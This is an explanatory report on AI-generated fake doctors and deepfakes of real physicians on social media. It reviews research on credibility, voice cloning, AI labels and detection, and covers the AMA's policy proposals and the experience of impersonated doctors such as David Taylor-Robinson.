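A doctor's title in the sender's name can make a medical post more believable. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed medical posts in the style of X to 180 people in 27 countries. They randomly varied whether the sender's display name had no title, "Dr." or "MD", and measured how much the post changed each person's trust in a medical statement.

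Both titles raised credibility by about the same amount. The title accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in the results, which is roughly 0.7 points on a seven-point scale if the three groups were equal in size. With "Dr.", readers moved 18 percent of the way from their starting opinion to full belief, compared with 0.3 percent without a title. The team calls the effect small, but it seems quite large for a title that anyone can type.

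Neither a link to a scientific source nor a medical background in the sender's profile made a detectable difference. With only 180 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect modest effects of either.

The participants were mostly aged 20 to 30 and read text instead of watching videos. The statements also seem to have had scientific support, because the team wanted to know how real doctors could be more persuasive. The experiment is good evidence that a title adds credibility, but it doesn't show that a title can make an absurd claim believable.

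Viewers also judge speakers by what they say. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated the credibility of AI-generated health dialogues. An accurate dialogue scored 5.3 on average, a moderately pseudoscientific one 3.7 and an extremely pseudoscientific one 3.4, though the difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance. People's willingness to share the dialogues didn't differ significantly either, so they may pass on claims they don't find very credible.

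### Titles, fear and sales links

In *Visual Authority and the Rhetoric of Health Misinformation*, Zarei, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied how authority and selling go together in 152 health videos from YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. They started with influencers notorious for health misinformation, then added videos the platforms recommended next. An AI model recorded 26 features of each video, and the researchers checked 30 videos by hand.

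Someone claimed a professional title in 55 percent of the videos. Of these, 51 percent used fear or urgency, compared with 19 percent of the rest. They were also more likely to ask viewers to share or subscribe (61 percent against 25) and to criticise mainstream medicine (60 percent against 22). Claiming a title while criticising mainstream medicine is useful to a seller, because viewers who distrust doctors can still feel they are taking a doctor's advice. About 73 percent of the videos that displayed books or certificates promoted a product or link, compared with 40 percent of the others.

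The study didn't include viewers, so it can't show that certificates make people buy. Sellers may use certificates because they work or because other sellers use them. The percentages also don't describe health videos in general, given where the sample started.

White coats appeared in only 5 percent of the study's videos, or about seven, and just one video was set in a clinic. Fake AI doctors dress as doctors far more often, possibly because an unfamiliar avatar has only a few seconds to look like an expert. The accounts in the study all had more than 100,000 followers, and a well-known influencer may not need a costume.

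Viewers are also used to seeing credentials that nobody has checked, so one more self-described expert doesn't look unusual. Pew Research Center's *Moms, Coaches, Doctors, Entrepreneurs* (2026) examined the profiles of 6,828 popular health and wellness influencers. About 41 percent called themselves health professionals of some kind, but only 17 percent claimed to be conventional ones such as doctors, dentists or nurses.

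### Older doctors seem more credible

*Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed adults at community health centres in Changsha, China. In the study, 294 people saw AI-generated doctors aged 25, 40 and 60, and another 300 saw real human faces of the same ages. Participants rated each doctor's credibility on a scale from 3 to 15.

The 60-year-old had a median score of 14 in both groups. The 25-year-old scored 10 as an AI doctor and 11 as a human. In both groups, the median gap between the oldest and youngest doctor was 3 points, a quarter of the scale. This fits the preference for elderly avatars among makers like Harry Chang.

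But the study doesn't show that viewers are fooled. Although it was about health videos, participants judged still images with the doctor's age written on them. They also knew whether the doctors were AI or human, and the researchers checked that they could tell the difference.

The equal scores of 14 suggest another possibility, that an older face seems credible even to people who know that AI made it. However, a fair comparison would need random assignment, and the two groups were separate samples. The people who rated the human doctors also used social media more.

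Liu and colleagues conclude that AI doctors can help patients avoid age stereotypes, which is hard to reconcile with a 3-point gap in both groups. They base this on the finding that heavier users of social media showed a smaller gap, but only when they rated AI doctors. This correlation doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's stereotype.

### Can people hear the difference?

A deepfake of a real doctor also needs a convincing voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used a commercial tool to clone the voices of 220 people, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

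Listeners judged a real clip and an AI clone of the same speaker to be one person about 80 percent of the time. The median for two real clips of one person was 100 percent, so the clones were good but not perfect. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11 percent, so listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything. The researchers hadn't told them that some of the voices might be AI, so they were in a similar position to someone scrolling through a feed.

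Another 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and had to say whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the AI clips and 67 percent of the real ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Half the clips were AI-generated, so about 35 percent of the clips that listeners called AI were real people. If the listeners had been more suspicious, they would have caught more clones but also rejected more real speakers.

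The average clip lasted about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. The listeners also didn't know the speakers. Someone who has watched Hilary Jones on television for decades might notice a wrong intonation, or might hear what they expect to hear. But cloning tools have improved since 2024, so listeners today may do worse.

Viewers who mistake a fake voice for a real one may still not believe what it says. For example, a viewer can be sure that the man in the video is Jones and still think that hemp gummies won't lower their blood pressure.

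### Does a fake video persuade better than text?

Researchers have found that deepfakes can change beliefs, but not that they do so better than other false information. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024. Fake videos of politicians lowered viewers' opinions of them, in one experiment even though viewers didn't find the video credible. Only six of the studies compared deepfakes with text or with text and a photo, and their results conflict:

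- Two found that people rated deepfakes as more vivid and credible.
- Two found that deepfakes were no more credible than text.
- Two found that deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories.

The researchers always measured the effect immediately after the video, and none measured real-life behaviour. Many of the deepfakes featured politicians or film actors, who aren't much like an unknown cardiologist.

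Fake doctors can mislead people even if video is no more convincing than text, since false text misleads people too. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 697 participants rated false tweets as true more often when GPT-3, an old language model, had written them than when humans had. A video may also reach people who would never open an article with the same claim. Two-thirds of Americans who get health information from influencers or podcasts mostly come across it by chance, according to Pew Research Center.

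Popularity may also make fake doctors more believable. In one experiment in Ching and colleagues' review, a higher view count made a deepfake more credible, and a higher follower count made it seem more authentic. If this applies to fake doctors, the 1.3 million followers of "Dr. John Valentine" help persuade new viewers.

Repetition may also make the videos more convincing. Malkoç points to the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer the more often people hear it, largely regardless of the source. Video makers copy one another's scripts, so a viewer may hear the same claim from a fake surgeon, nun and farmer and assume that three people reached the same conclusion.

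The experiment by Spearing and colleagues is closer to that of an AI-generated doctor, because the speaker was a stranger. They gave 1,250 people in the United Kingdom a written account of an invented hit-and-run accident. About four-fifths of them then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a politician of being the driver. These viewers rated the politician guiltier than people who only read the account did, even when they had been warned that the video was probably fake. The differences between the groups explained about a third of the variation in guilt scores, which is a large effect. The experiment shows that an AI-generated stranger can influence people, but it doesn't show that she does so better than a written statement would, because the people who saw no video never encountered the accusation.

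In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent. The team expected viewers to trust the Indian accent less, but viewers trusted it slightly more. The team suggests that flaws in a synthetic voice may be harder to hear in an unfamiliar accent. This might also help invented Siberian healers and Tibetan monks seem credible, though the accent explained only about 1 percent of the variation in guilt scores.

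### Are older people easier to fool?

Older people see more unreliable health information online, but most of them see very little. Benjamin Lyons and colleagues followed the web browsing of 1,059 US adults (HealthDay, *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age*, 2026) for four weeks. Only 13 percent visited even one low-credibility health site, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, and such visits made up 3 percent of all health browsing. A tenth of participants accounted for more than three-quarters of the visits, and the most frequent visitors were mostly older adults, particularly those who read right-leaning news.

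The pattern on YouTube was similar. Henry reports in *Older people are more likely to be exposed to online health misinformation* that older people watched less YouTube than younger people, but that a larger share of what they watched came from low-credibility sources.

These results make it plausible that a small group of older people watches a lot of fake doctors while most people watch hardly any. They don't prove it, because the study covered websites and YouTube but not the feeds on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. People mostly reached the unreliable sites directly or from similar sites, and seldom through Facebook or Google. Fake doctors often reach people through recommendations, so their audience could be much broader, and possibly younger.

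Seeing a false health claim doesn't mean a viewer believes it. People who already believed such claims were more likely to visit unreliable sites, so in some cases the belief probably came before the visit.

Surveys don't suggest that older people are especially trusting. Half of Americans under 50 get health information from influencers or podcasts, compared with 40 percent of all adults. The figure is 57 percent for women under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly 6 in 10 young women get health and wellness information*. It is up to 35 percent for older Americans, according to Harvard Health Publishing's *Many older adults get health information from self-defined experts online*. Users aged 65 and over are also the most sceptical, with 36 percent trusting little or none of the information and only 8 percent trusting most or all of it.

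Even so, 8 percent of 35 percent is nearly 3 percent of older Americans. The United States has about 60 million people aged 65 and over, so up to 1.7 million of them may trust most of what health influencers tell them. A seller needs only a few thousand buyers. (Pew asked about influencers in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of an AI-generated one without knowing it.)

Pew also asked why people use these sources. Fourteen percent said a major reason was to learn about things they don't want to ask their doctor, and another 34 percent called this a minor reason. This could help explain the audience for videos about menopause, prostates and weight. A viewer who is too embarrassed to raise a subject with a real doctor is also unlikely to ask one whether a video about it is true.

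In *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) finds that older people often identify falsehoods correctly in surveys, yet read and share more unreliable content than younger people do. He attributes this to motivation and context rather than simple cognitive decline. But in a national survey analysed in *Age Variation Among US Adults’ Social Media Experiences and Beliefs*, people aged 50 to 74 were more likely than younger adults to agree strongly that health falsehoods on social media are hard to detect.

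Both findings can be right, because people can find a task difficult and still do it well when a researcher asks them to stop and judge each claim. They get no such prompt while scrolling with a sore knee. If fake doctors do sell more to older people, it may be because older people have more ailments and see more of the ads, not because they are more gullible.

### AI-generated health workers who correct false beliefs

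An AI-generated presenter can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* with 434 women in Delhi who had little education and believed at least one false claim about women's health, such as that vaccines cause infertility or that childlessness is a curse.

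The researchers randomly assigned the women to one of two 12-minute videos or to a control group that saw no video. In both videos, an AI-generated community health worker spoke the same Hindi script. One video used "Ganga Devi", who looked like a local woman, and the other used "Amy", who looked Western. Belief scores ran from −1, for fully accepting the false claims, to +1, for fully rejecting them. Ganga Devi's viewers improved by 0.12 and Amy's by 0.06. A gain of 0.12 is roughly equal to a woman changing one of her five answers by one step on a five-point scale.

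The study's headline figure, a 30 percent reduction in false belief, overstates the video's effect. It comes from comparing Ganga Devi's viewers after the video with the control group, but her viewers had already scored higher before the video began (0.20 against 0.04). That initial difference accounts for more than half of the final gap. From their own starting scores, the women moved about 15 percent of the way to fully rejecting the false claims.

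The comparison between the two presenters is more reliable, because both used the same words and the team adjusted for starting scores. Ganga Devi's viewers scored 0.10 higher at the end than Amy's, a fairly small difference of 0.31 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared after two weeks and returned after three, so the measurements were probably noisy. The advantage was also much larger for beliefs that families enforce, such as blaming women for infertility, than for gaps in medical knowledge.

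This is the best experimental evidence that an invented health worker can change what people believe, and that looking like a neighbour helps. Both presenters said at the start that they were artificial, yet about half the women judged the presenter to be a real person. The result is encouraging for public health agencies, which could make such videos cheaply in many languages. Sellers could also use it to design fake characters, such as a grandmother who promotes beetroot capsules.

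The effect may not be as large for false claims, because health workers had reviewed these scripts and accurate information may be easier to believe. The women watched in groups at literacy centres and then told an interviewer what they believed, so some may have given the answer they thought she wanted. The researchers didn't check whether anyone got vaccinated or went to a doctor.

### The missing experiment

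None of these studies randomly assigned viewers of the age that advertisers target to watch a synthetic doctor make a false claim, and then recorded what the viewers did. Li and colleagues tested titles on mostly young readers, and Rani and colleagues tested accurate videos. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much a fake doctor increases belief in a claim that people might have believed anyway.

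A simple experiment could test whether people are more likely to believe a health claim when it seems to come from a doctor. Researchers could choose a harmless false claim, such as that onion slices on the soles of the feet draw out toxins, and recruit people over 60. Participants would scroll through an imitation feed that presents the same script in one of three randomly assigned versions: spoken by a synthetic doctor, spoken by an avatar in ordinary clothes, or written as plain text. They would also get $10, which they could keep or spend on a "detox" foot patch shown in the feed. Afterward, the researchers would explain the deception and refund anyone who bought the patch.

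If 10 percent of viewers bought the patch after watching the ordinary avatar and 15 percent did after watching the doctor avatar, a study with about 700 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Another group could watch a real doctor read the same script, to separate the effect of the white coat from the effect of AI.

The researchers should also contact everyone again a month later, because people sometimes remember a claim after forgetting why they doubted it. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. A viewer who dismisses the onion video today might vaguely remember it as medical advice when her feet hurt later.

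## What happens to real doctors whose faces are copied?

On August 11, 2025, a colleague at the University of Liverpool emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a doctor who specialises in children's public health, and asked, "Are you aware you are on TikTok?" Taylor-Robinson doesn't use TikTok and didn't know about the videos. They showed him talking about the menopause, which isn't his field.

In *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact investigated fake videos of a professor of public health. Someone had used AI to alter footage of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference about the north-south divide in health. In the altered version, he appeared to explain "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks one leg out of bed. Other videos used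 footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee that May. A suspicious viewer who looked him up would have found a real professor of public health, and would have had to read further to learn that he studies children rather than menopause.

The university reported the videos to TikTok, which replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported the posts themselves. A couple of days later, TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. The Health Foundation, a charity that funds Full Fact's work on health, heard about the problem and contacted Full Fact on his behalf.

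Full Fact emailed TikTok on September 24, and TikTok then permanently banned the account, "better_healthy_life". At least 44 days had passed since the colleague's email, a delay TikTok blamed on a moderation error. By then, the thermometer leg video had 459 comments, 2,878 bookmarks and more than 365,000 views. Full Fact doesn't say how many of the views came after the university's complaint, so it's unclear how many an earlier removal would have prevented.

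Some viewers seem to have considered buying the product. "It sounds good to try these but expensive", one wrote. A friend of Taylor-Robinson's said that his wife had almost believed the video before their daughter pointed out it was fake. This single anecdote suggests that having a connection to the real person doesn't always help people spot a fake.

The same account had posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, apparently based on his talk at the same conference. Selbie called the imitation "amazing" and the content "total nonsense". Another video seemed to show the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich discussing the menopause in both an American and a British accent. None of these three people is a menopause expert. The account's owner probably cared less about expertise than about finding clear footage of somebody speaking with authority, which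 exists for any doctor who has given a filmed talk.

### What the Wellness Nest links show

Near the end of the "thermometer leg" video, the fake Taylor-Robinson recommends a menopause probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company. He claims that women he works with sleep better on it, and asks husbands to share the video. Probiotics are live microorganisms, but he names only plant extracts. The link was in the account's profile.

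Many of the accounts that posted deepfakes included links to the Wellness Nest website, and some of the links contained "?ref=" followed by a code. Online shops commonly use these codes to record who referred a customer and should get the commission. Wellness Nest does pay affiliates, so the people who posted the videos were probably hoping for a share of the sales. But the links don't prove that Wellness Nest paid them, approved their accounts or knew about the deepfakes. An account name such as "WellnessNest UK" doesn't prove that the company runs the account either, because anyone can choose a name like that.

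Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. It also pointed to its July 2025 blog post, written after the French newspaper 20 Minutes reported on similar fakes. In the post, it denied ever using AI-generated content and said its rules forbid affiliates to exaggerate what the products do. It admitted that some promotions "go too far" and said a small team couldn't monitor affiliates around the world.

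If Wellness Nest can't monitor its affiliates, it's hard to see how it could be sure that none of them ran these accounts. It could presumably look up the referral codes in its own records. When Full Fact asked, the company didn't say whether the links belonged to its affiliate programme, whether they had led to sales, or whether it had ever dropped an affiliate over deepfakes.

It also didn't answer a question about a blog called SinhMMO, which explains how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes. The blog links to guides on choosing people to impersonate, copying their voices and avoiding the platforms' detection systems. Someone could have written this without the company's knowledge, but it is good evidence that people who make deepfakes saw the affiliate programme as a way to get paid.

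### Podcasters, professors and hospital staff

Doctors who appear on podcasts are easy to copy because a long interview provides plenty of clear video and speech. Full Fact found TikTok fakes of the Stanford urologist Michael Eisenberg and the Harvard stress specialist Aditi Nerurkar. Sean Mackey, a Stanford professor of anaesthesiology who had also been copied, warned that people might "abandon proven therapies".

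The orthopaedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening host the podcast "Talking With Docs". Science Feedback found a fake in which Zalzal wears a cap with the podcast's logo. The fake Weening recommends turmeric for high blood sugar, a condition that has little to do with orthopaedics.

Belgium had three major incidents in about six months, according to Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026). In August 2026, the university hospital UZ Gent warned the public about AI-generated videos that seemed to show medical professionals recommending supplements and medicines. One of the professionals shown, Professor Piet Hoebeke, went to the police. The hospital said none of its staff had made or approved the videos. Scammers had earlier copied two doctors at another university hospital, UZ Leuven: the virologist Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt, whom they showed promoting a homeopathic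 slimming product.

UZ Leuven had already faced simpler fakes. In *Fake advertising on social media* (2025), the hospital disowned Facebook and Instagram ads that used its name and logo. It said it was reporting the account to Meta and had informed its legal department. The statement doesn't mention AI.

### What a copied doctor can do

Doctors often find out by chance that their faces have been copied. A friend sent Maurice Sholas, a children's rehabilitation specialist in New Orleans, a fake TikTok clip of him selling vitamin supplements, according to AARP's *Deepfake Doctors*. A doctor quoted in EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’* asked whoever had posted the video of them to remove it, but "they just blocked me".

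Reporting a video to the platform can fail for trivial reasons. In May 2026, a faked news interview on Facebook showed the New Zealand eye surgeon Divya Perumal promoting a product that supposedly reversed glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that draws on an article by Perumal, says she contacted the police, the online safety agency Netsafe and two professional bodies. She also tried to report the video to Meta, but the form required the web address of a post, and the video was a paid ad that didn't have one.

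A successful report to the platform may remove only one copy of a fake. The British television doctor Hilary Jones hired an investigator to track his deepfakes, and complained that when one came down, another would "pop up the next day under a different name", according to a 2024 AFP story carried by NDTV. APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Hirschhausen und Abnehmmittel* reports more than 2,000 fakes of the German doctor and broadcaster Eckart von Hirschhausen. At 15 minutes each, finding and reporting them all would take him more than 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and scammers could post new ones in the meantime.

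Warning patients is faster because the doctor doesn't need the platform's agreement. But the warning mostly reaches people who already follow the doctor or the hospital, while the ads reach strangers. The videos also stay online. The hosts of "Talking With Docs" warned their Facebook followers in January 2026, and Science Feedback still found fakes of them on TikTok the next month. Hospitals can at least give people one place to report fakes. UZ Gent sent people to a national address for suspicious messages, and the Dutch university hospital Radboudumc created its own form. Radboudumc's *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers* explains that it's difficult to intercept every deepfake.

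An employer can also complain to the platform, though the University of Liverpool complained to TikTok without success. Fact-checkers had more success. TikTok acted after Full Fact wrote about Taylor-Robinson and the Stanford doctors, and after Science Feedback wrote about the podcast hosts. It may take complaints more seriously when they come from someone about to publish an article. But these cases are a biased sample, because a doctor whose first report works has no reason to contact a fact-checker. There are also far too few fact-checkers to help every doctor, and their help doesn't always work. When Full Fact published its investigation, it could see no sign that Meta had acted on the accounts it had flagged.

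A lawsuit is probably the slowest option. To sue an anonymous uploader, the doctor first has to identify them, which may require a court order against the platform. The account details may be false or lead to someone in another country. Winning against one uploader also doesn't remove copies posted by other people. A doctor could sue the supplement seller instead, but would probably have to connect the seller to the video, and the Wellness Nest links show how hard that can be. Michel Cymes, a French television doctor, told AFP in May 2024 that he was taking legal action against Meta over scams that used his image.

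Doctors whose faces are copied might even be sued if a patient follows the fake's advice and comes to harm. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), raised this possibility in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026). Such a claim looks weak because the doctor neither gave the advice nor treated the patient, but defending against it would still cost money. The AMA is seeking guidance on whether malpractice and cyber insurance could help.

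### The American Medical Association's proposals

Writing in the health publication STAT in February 2026, Whyte called for federal action, as summarised in *Federal action needed to protect patients, physicians from deepfakes* (2026). In April, the AMA followed with seven principles for lawmakers and companies.

The main protection proposed in the AMA's *AI-Generated Deepfakes* is a consent requirement. Anyone who wanted to use a physician's name, face or voice in AI-generated content would need separate, explicit permission stating how and where the content would appear, for what purpose and for how long. A general clause in an employment contract wouldn't count, and the doctor could withdraw consent if the risks changed. The law would treat a fake endorsement as deceptive if it was likely to mislead "a reasonable patient".

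Someone who is already breaking TikTok's rules anonymously is unlikely to ask for consent. The duties on companies look more useful, because companies are easier to find. Advertisers would have to check that a doctor had agreed before using the doctor's identity in health marketing. Platforms would have to remove health deepfakes rapidly, though the AMA doesn't specify a deadline. They would also have to keep logs of how AI-generated content was made and distributed. These logs could help identify an uploader, but TikTok can't record what somebody did in another company's software.

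The AMA also wants a federal agency to investigate cases, seek penalties and publish an annual report on impersonations and removals. The report would be valuable on its own, because nobody knows how many doctors have been copied.

Another AMA principle is that doctors shouldn't have to search for fakes of themselves. This is fair, but a platform can't recognise a copied face without a picture to compare it with, so millions of health workers might have to give TikTok and Meta their facial data. The AMA doesn't explain how it would avoid this.

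Most of the proposals would not cover synthetic doctors such as "Dr. John Valentine", who has no real identity to protect. The exception is a proposed ban on health professional titles in AI-generated content, but it could also cover a clearly labelled "doctor" avatar that a hospital uses to explain an operation. EMARKETER's *Doctor deepfakes prompt AMA policy framework* notes that companies already use AI-generated doctors as virtual assistants and in educational content, and that regulation would put these uses under more scrutiny. According to Pierce's *New AMA Guidelines Counter AI Deepfakes Impersonating Physicians*, the AMA itself accepts that such media can help with medical education and patient engagement. A ban limited to avatars that viewers could mistake for human doctors would avoid most of this problem.

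A doctor could also abuse fast removal by claiming that a genuine video they regret is a deepfake, and the AMA's principles don't include an appeal for the person who posted it. The principles also focus on physicians, so it's unclear how much they would help people like Mary-Frances O'Connor, a research psychologist at the University of Arizona whose likeness Full Fact also found copied on TikTok.

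None of this is binding. Shannon Curtis, who develops policy at the AMA, said in an interview that the organisation wants legal duties, enforced by an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (Narang, 2026, *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*). In September, *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026) reported that Canadian doctors still had no clear way to get the videos taken down.

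### Damage to a doctor's name and to trust in medicine

The harm to individual doctors is real, though hard to measure. CNN's Sanjay Gupta said on the network's podcast that recent fakes had deceived some of his acquaintances. Whyte told Pierce that copied doctors suffer personally and professionally, but Pierce's article describes the loss of patients' trust only as a possibility and documents no case of it. Whyte also thinks that many doctors keep quiet out of embarrassment, in which case there are more victims than the published cases suggest.

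A fake can damage other doctors' reputations too. One Facebook ad led to a video in which the Australian diabetes specialist Jonathan Shaw seemed to call doctors who still prescribe the diabetes drug metformin "idiots". A patient who believed the video might have thought less of their own doctor. According to InSight+, the video confused people with diabetes, but that doesn't show that they stopped trusting their doctors.

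Whyte and Science Feedback both fear that deepfakes will reduce trust in medicine generally. People who believe a fake may come to distrust real doctors, particularly if the fake attacks the profession, as Perumal's did by calling the medical industry a cartel. Others may realise that a video is fake and start to doubt genuine doctors online. Some of that doubt would be sensible, but it would do harm if people also began to ignore real public health advice or their own doctors.

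There is hardly any evidence that either has happened on a large scale. Gallup found that Americans' trust in doctors' ethics has fallen since 2021, but that period includes much of the pandemic and began before doctor deepfakes were common. EMARKETER cites a survey in which only 22 percent of consumers felt confident they could spot a deepfake or AI scam, but this measures confidence in their own ability, not trust in doctors. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust their own doctor less after learning that a medical video was fake.

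Many viewers may never learn that a video was fake. When TikTok deletes one, people who watched it a month earlier may not notice. If people come to distrust doctors online, hospital warnings and news reports may be partly responsible, since they also reach people who have never seen a fake.

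## Do AI labels and warnings protect viewers?

"Emilio Vega's" ear-cleaning video carries Meta's AI label. It has 6.5 million views and comments thanking the "doctor". According to Maldita.es, the accompanying text also reads "synthetic performer-ad", meaning a computer-generated figure is advertising something.

So a label doesn't stop a fake from spreading, though this one may still have helped. Nobody knows how many views the video would have had without it, and people who noticed it may have scrolled on without commenting. The grateful commenters may never have seen it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that Instagram puts some AI labels only in a post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. A viewer could also read both notices and conclude that a real doctor had used AI to make the video.

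### How a video gets its label

The simplest way to label AI content is to have uploaders declare that they used AI. Most large platforms require this for realistic content, but people who post videos of fake doctors have little reason to comply.

Platforms also add labels themselves. They know when someone has used their own AI tools. For other files, they mostly look for provenance data, which records how a file was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An AI tool that follows it attaches a signed record to each file, with details such as the tool's name and the editing history. The signature exposes later tampering with the record, but the record can still be separated from the file. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that taking a screenshot of an image is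 enough to lose it.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. SynthID, for example, changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but Google's software can detect. It is only there if the company behind the AI tool added it, though. Rijsbosch and colleagues made eight videos with eight different tools, and only the one from Google's tool carried SynthID. A SynthID check would have missed the other seven. (The team also found the watermark in images from OpenAI and Runway, so it no longer proves that content came from Google's own tools.)

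The eight videos were part of a larger test. The researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and 15 of these files contained some machine-readable sign of AI. In September 2026, they posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and waited a day. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. The researchers hadn't tried to hide that the files were AI-generated, so an operator who removes the provenance data first would probably be caught less often. The platforms also stripped most of that data from the posts themselves, which leaves less to detect when somebody downloads a fake and uploads it elsewhere.

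Labels were rarer on the fakes already circulating. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war", "police" and "climate" and found 43 realistic fakes, of which only 14 (33 percent) had a platform's label. With so few posts, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 48 percent, and none of the search terms concerned health. The researchers counted a post only if they saw clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five other posts had labels although the researchers saw no clear signs of AI in them. Unless those labels were mistakes, the platforms had identified AI content that the researchers missed.

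When a file has neither provenance data nor a watermark, a platform or a suspicious viewer can try a detector such as Hive, an online tool that scores how likely it is that AI made the content. Detectors like this are usually AI models trained on examples of real and generated content to recognise faint statistical traces. They can fail when a new video generator leaves different traces or when someone has edited the file. The score is therefore an estimate, unlike a watermark, which a company adds deliberately.

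Even a good detector wrongly flags many videos when most of the videos it checks are real. Suppose it catches 90 percent of AI videos, wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones, and checks 1,000 videos, of which 100 are AI. It flags 90 AI videos and 45 real ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. A platform that acted on every flag would label many genuine doctors' videos as AI. YouTube lets creators remove a label from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

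### Many people believe a video they know is fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested explicit warnings on 673 people. In the first two experiments, participants watched a fake video, supposedly filmed in secret, in which a local official named John Carter admits to taking a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. The third experiment used a video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat, a moral lapse rather than a crime.

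The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | Incriminating words hidden | Fake video, no warning | Fake video, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first experiment | 12% | not tested | 53% |
| Bribe, second experiment | 10% | 86% | 47% |
| Vegan influencer | not tested | 88% | 56% |

In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the video's effect. The share of guilty verdicts was 76 percentage points higher than in the control group among viewers who weren't warned, and 37 points higher among those who were. This estimate is rough because the two groups had only 37 and 34 people. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining effect, since across the three experiments, about half of the people who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

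Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. It didn't make people more likely to call the video fake, but it made them less sure of Carter's guilt, even when the video was a genuine recording of the actor. The researchers advise against such warnings, which may increase distrust of all videos.

They also note that Carter is a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, so some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Few people think a film's murderer is innocent just because the film is fiction. If participants reasoned this way, the experiments overstate how much a known fake influences people.

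The experiments by Spearing and colleagues, in which an AI-generated witness accuses a politician of a hit-and-run, have the same weakness but more closely resemble the case of a fake doctor. In the first experiment, a warning accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how fake the video seemed, but 14 percent of the variation in how reliable it seemed and 13 percent in how guilty people thought the politician was.

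In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the witness as either "Dr Anjali Patel", a respected local GP (a family doctor), or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. People rated the GP's video as more reliable but no less likely to be fake, so a title can add trust without making viewers more certain that the speaker exists. The warning reduced guilt ratings more for the GP than for the socialite, perhaps because people trusted the GP more to begin with. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect the GP's video had without a warning.

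These warnings were much more forceful than Instagram's. Spearing and colleagues warned that the content was "likely to be false" and showed the warning on its own for at least five seconds. A small "AI info" label would probably have less effect.

### From car crashes to turmeric

A confession is worthless as evidence once the viewer knows it's fake, but a reminder to take blood pressure tablets is good advice even from a cartoon character. A viewer who notices an AI label therefore has less reason to reject a claim about turmeric than to reject Carter's confession, so labels may change beliefs about health even less than the warnings changed verdicts. But viewers can ask a pharmacist about turmeric, while the participants had little evidence besides the video. The problem of fictional characters would also disappear, since turmeric's effect on blood sugar doesn't depend on a story.

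The closest evidence on health comes from written text. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people answers to health questions and labelled each answer, sometimes falsely, as the work of AI or of human professionals. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.82 with the AI label and 4.04 with the human label, regardless of who had written the answer. The difference is small, and 3.82 is still a high score. The study had no unlabelled answers, so part of the gap may come from the words "human professionals" raising trust. A fake doctor's white coat has a similar effect and is much easier to see than an AI label.

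About nine in ten participants were under 35. The researchers had also screened the AI-written answers against the professionals' answers, so the study doesn't show what a label does to bad advice. Other experiments with text give conflicting results:

- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found the drop in its title but few wider effects.
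- Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. The labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were, although most participants believed the labels.
- Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people. An AI disclosure made correct posts less credible and false ones *more* credible.

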